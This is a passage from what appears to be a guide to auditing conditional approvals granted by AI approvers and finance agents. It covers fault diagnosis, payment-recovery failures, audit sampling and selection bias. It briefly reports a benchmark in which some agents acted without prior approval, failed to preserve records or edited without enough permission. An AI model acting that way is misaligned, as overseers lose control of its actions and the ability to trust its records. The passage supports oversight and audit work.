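Deng and colleagues recommend starting from the recorded decision and looking for the first point at which later records disagree with it:

- If the agent never made a tool call for an approved action, the model probably misread the decision or lost track of the work.
- If the agent made the call but the harness didn't run it, or ran an outdated version, the fault is in scheduling or in the way the harness handles revised decisions.
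- If the action ran after a rejection, some part of the workflow isn't checking the answer.

This procedure identified every fault in a set of 120 artificial logs, but real logs can contain several faults at once.

A restart needs one more comparison, between the harness's own ledger and the system it acted on. Xu defines five failures, which look like this for a payment:

| Failure | Bank's records | Harness's ledger |
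|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Two payments for one approval | Any entry |
| Lost | No payment | Complete |
| Orphaned | One payment | No final entry |
| Ambiguous | Payment or no payment | Can't determine whether the payment happened |
| Unresolved | Payment or no payment | Still in progress after an attempt to recover |

In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, three simple harnesses each repeated the action 117 times, while Xu's full system never did. A version that prevented duplicates but didn't query the other system couldn't determine the outcome after any of 100 crashes. Recovery therefore requires finding out whether the first payment went through, as well as preventing a second. The full system ran at about one seventh of the speed of the simplest harness, which would hardly matter for supplier payments.

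### What to measure

For real approvals, the company should sort every condition that came due in a period into one of five groups. The numbers below are for an invented quarter with 1,000 conditions due.

| Outcome | Definition | Count in the system's records |
|---|---|---|
| Met on time | Sound evidence shows that someone met it by the original deadline | 880 |
| Met late | Someone met it within 30 days after the original deadline | 50 |
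| Waived | Someone with authority released it before the deadline | 30 |
| Lapsed and noticed | Nobody met it within 30 days, and someone recorded the lapse before the audit | 40 |
| Lapsed unnoticed | Nobody met it, and the audit was the first to find out | 0 |

An extension doesn't move a condition into the first group, and a waiver granted after the deadline counts as a lapse. Otherwise, a manager could improve the figures by excusing failures afterward. Conditions met late lapsed for a time, but they get their own row because someone eventually met them. Only follow-up conditions belong in that row. If the bank confirms an account after the payment has left, the prior condition has lapsed. If a reserve breaches a continuing condition, that condition has lapsed even if the reserve later recovers.

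The last row is always zero in the system's own records, because a lapse enters the records only when somebody notices it. The company can estimate the true number only by auditing conditions that the system has marked as met.

The auditor should check both the outcome and whether each act matched its approval. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, agents acted without a matching prior approval in 21 of 159 attempts on six multi-step tasks. In a set of shorter tasks, 58 of the 574 attempts with an acceptable main answer failed a separate check on the agent's conduct. Some of those agents had not preserved records, and others had made edits without enough evidence of permission.

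### How many conditions to check

Suppose an auditor draws 59 conditions at random from those marked as met and finds sound evidence for every one. If 5% of the marked conditions had actually lapsed, the chance of drawing 59 good ones would be:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

If 5% of conditions had lapsed, a random sample of 59 would have less than a 5% chance of containing no lapses, so an auditor who finds none can say with 95% confidence that the lapse rate is below 5%. With 58 conditions, the chance would be 5.1%, slightly too high. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard for audit sampling, gives nearly the same example, with no failures in 60 items. A clean sample doesn't rule out lapses, because a sample of 59 would still come out clean 55% of the time if the true rate were 1%.

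When the sample contains lapses, the auditor needs the highest lapse rate, u, that could plausibly have produced so few. For k lapses in n conditions, u solves:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. The left side is the chance of finding k lapses or fewer if the true rate is u. Auditors usually look up the answer, and these upper limits come from McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*:

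| Sample size | No lapses | 1 lapse | 2 lapses | 3 lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 10.2% | 12.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% | 7.6% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 3.9% |

Suppose the auditor checks 100 of the 880 conditions marked as met on time and finds that 3 had lapsed. One receipt belongs to a different order, one file is blank, and one lists only 80 of 100 pumps. The best estimate is that 3% of the 880, or about 26, are unnoticed lapses, and the upper limit is 7.6%, or about 67. With the 40 lapses that people had noticed, the total for the quarter is about 66 and possibly as many as 107. By the best estimate, the company notices about 60% of its lapses.

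The auditor should choose the sample size before starting. Suppose an auditor who finds one lapse in 60 can check 40 more, since one lapse in 100 would bring the limit back below 5%. A system with a true lapse rate of 5% would then have two chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing would be about 6.5% instead of 5%.

Auditors also miss lapses. If the auditor recognizes only 80% of them, a clean sample has to contain 74 conditions instead of 59 to support the same conclusion. Planting a few known bad receipts in the sample would show how many the auditor catches.

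The list the auditor samples from matters as much as the sample's size. The PCAOB warns that sampling recorded items can't reveal omitted ones. If the finance agent wrote a condition in its rationale but no program created a record of it, a sample of condition records would never include it. The auditor should therefore also sample from the bank's list of payments and trace each sampled payment back to its approval. Under the standard, missing evidence should ordinarily count as a failure, even though the payment may have been proper.

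### Why large grants need their own sample

Suppose the quarter's 1,000 conditions include 8 on advances of $40,000 each and 992 on purchases of about $100 each. The 8 advances make up 0.8% of the conditions but more than three quarters of the money.

A random sample of 59 conditions has about a 62% chance of including none of the 8 on the large advances. If all 8 had lapsed, they would add only 0.8 percentage points to the overall lapse rate. The company could truthfully report a lapse rate below 5% while having no receipts for $320,000 of goods.

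The auditor should check all 8 and sample only from the rest. PCAOB likewise tells auditors to examine individually every item for which they can't justify the risk that sampling would miss an error. A company with several thousand large advances couldn't check them all, but it could draw another random sample of 59 from them and report that result separately. Mortgage buyers similarly add targeted loans to a random sample.

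### Testing whether conditions are a loophole

A conditional approval has worked as a loophole if the approver would have refused the request without the condition, and the condition then lapsed. With an AI approver, a company can estimate how often this happens by giving the approver the original material again and allowing it to answer only yes or no.

Suppose a company does this for 500 past conditional approvals, and the approver refuses 300 of them. If the conditions lapsed in 45 of those 300 cases, 9% of the 500 approvals worked as loopholes. The company should use exactly the same material and ask several times, because Yao and colleagues found that small changes in the surrounding material can reverse a close decision.

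It is harder to tell whether conditional approvals lead to more losses. Comparing them directly with outright approvals can be badly misleading, as these invented figures show:

| Requests | Outright approvals that led to a loss | Conditional approvals that led to a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 18 of 1,800 (1%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |
| High risk | 20 of 200 (10%) | 48 of 800 (6%) |
| All | 38 of 2,000 (1.9%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |

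Overall, conditional approvals lead to losses more than twice as often as outright approvals, but within each risk group they do as well or better. The overall figures are misleading because the approver attaches conditions mostly to risky requests. Splitting the requests by risk helps only if the company has recorded whatever made the approver hesitate. Closer checking can also distort the comparison, since a company that follows up on its conditional approvals will discover more of their losses.

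Refusals cause a different difficulty, because nobody knows how a refused advance would have turned out. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) calls this the selective labels problem, in which the data for judging a decision system come from that system's own decisions.

Researchers have had a similar dispute about mergers, which competition authorities often allow on conditions called remedies. The economist John Kwoka combined studies of completed mergers and concluded that US agencies were too willing to accept remedies that failed to protect competition. Vita rejects that conclusion in *Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*. Studies of completed mergers can cover only deals that went ahead and that somebody chose to study, so they may not represent all the mergers the agencies considered.

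A company that uses AI approvers can avoid much of this by assigning requests at random. *Leniency Designs* (2025) explains how economists estimate the effects of decisions by using cases assigned by chance to stricter and more lenient decision-makers, such as judges or patent examiners. Canale's results suggest that approvers based on different models would vary enough for this method, since on the same reviews one model used conditional approval every time it could and another about half the time.

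Suppose a company sends 1,000 borderline requests to each of two approvers, which either grant a request conditionally or refuse it:

| | Lenient approver | Strict approver | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional approvals | 900 | 500 | 400 |
| Losses | 40 | 20 | 20 |

The 400 extra approvals led to 20 extra losses, a rate of 5%. The company can weigh those losses against what it gained from the 400 purchases, then check whether the conditions had lapsed in the cases that led to losses. If most had lapsed, it needs better enforcement, but if most had been met, the approver was attaching the wrong conditions.

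This calculation assumes that the approvers differ only in how readily they grant requests. If the lenient one also writes vaguer conditions, some of the extra losses will come from the wording. The company can reduce that problem by giving both approvers the same fixed list of conditions to choose from.
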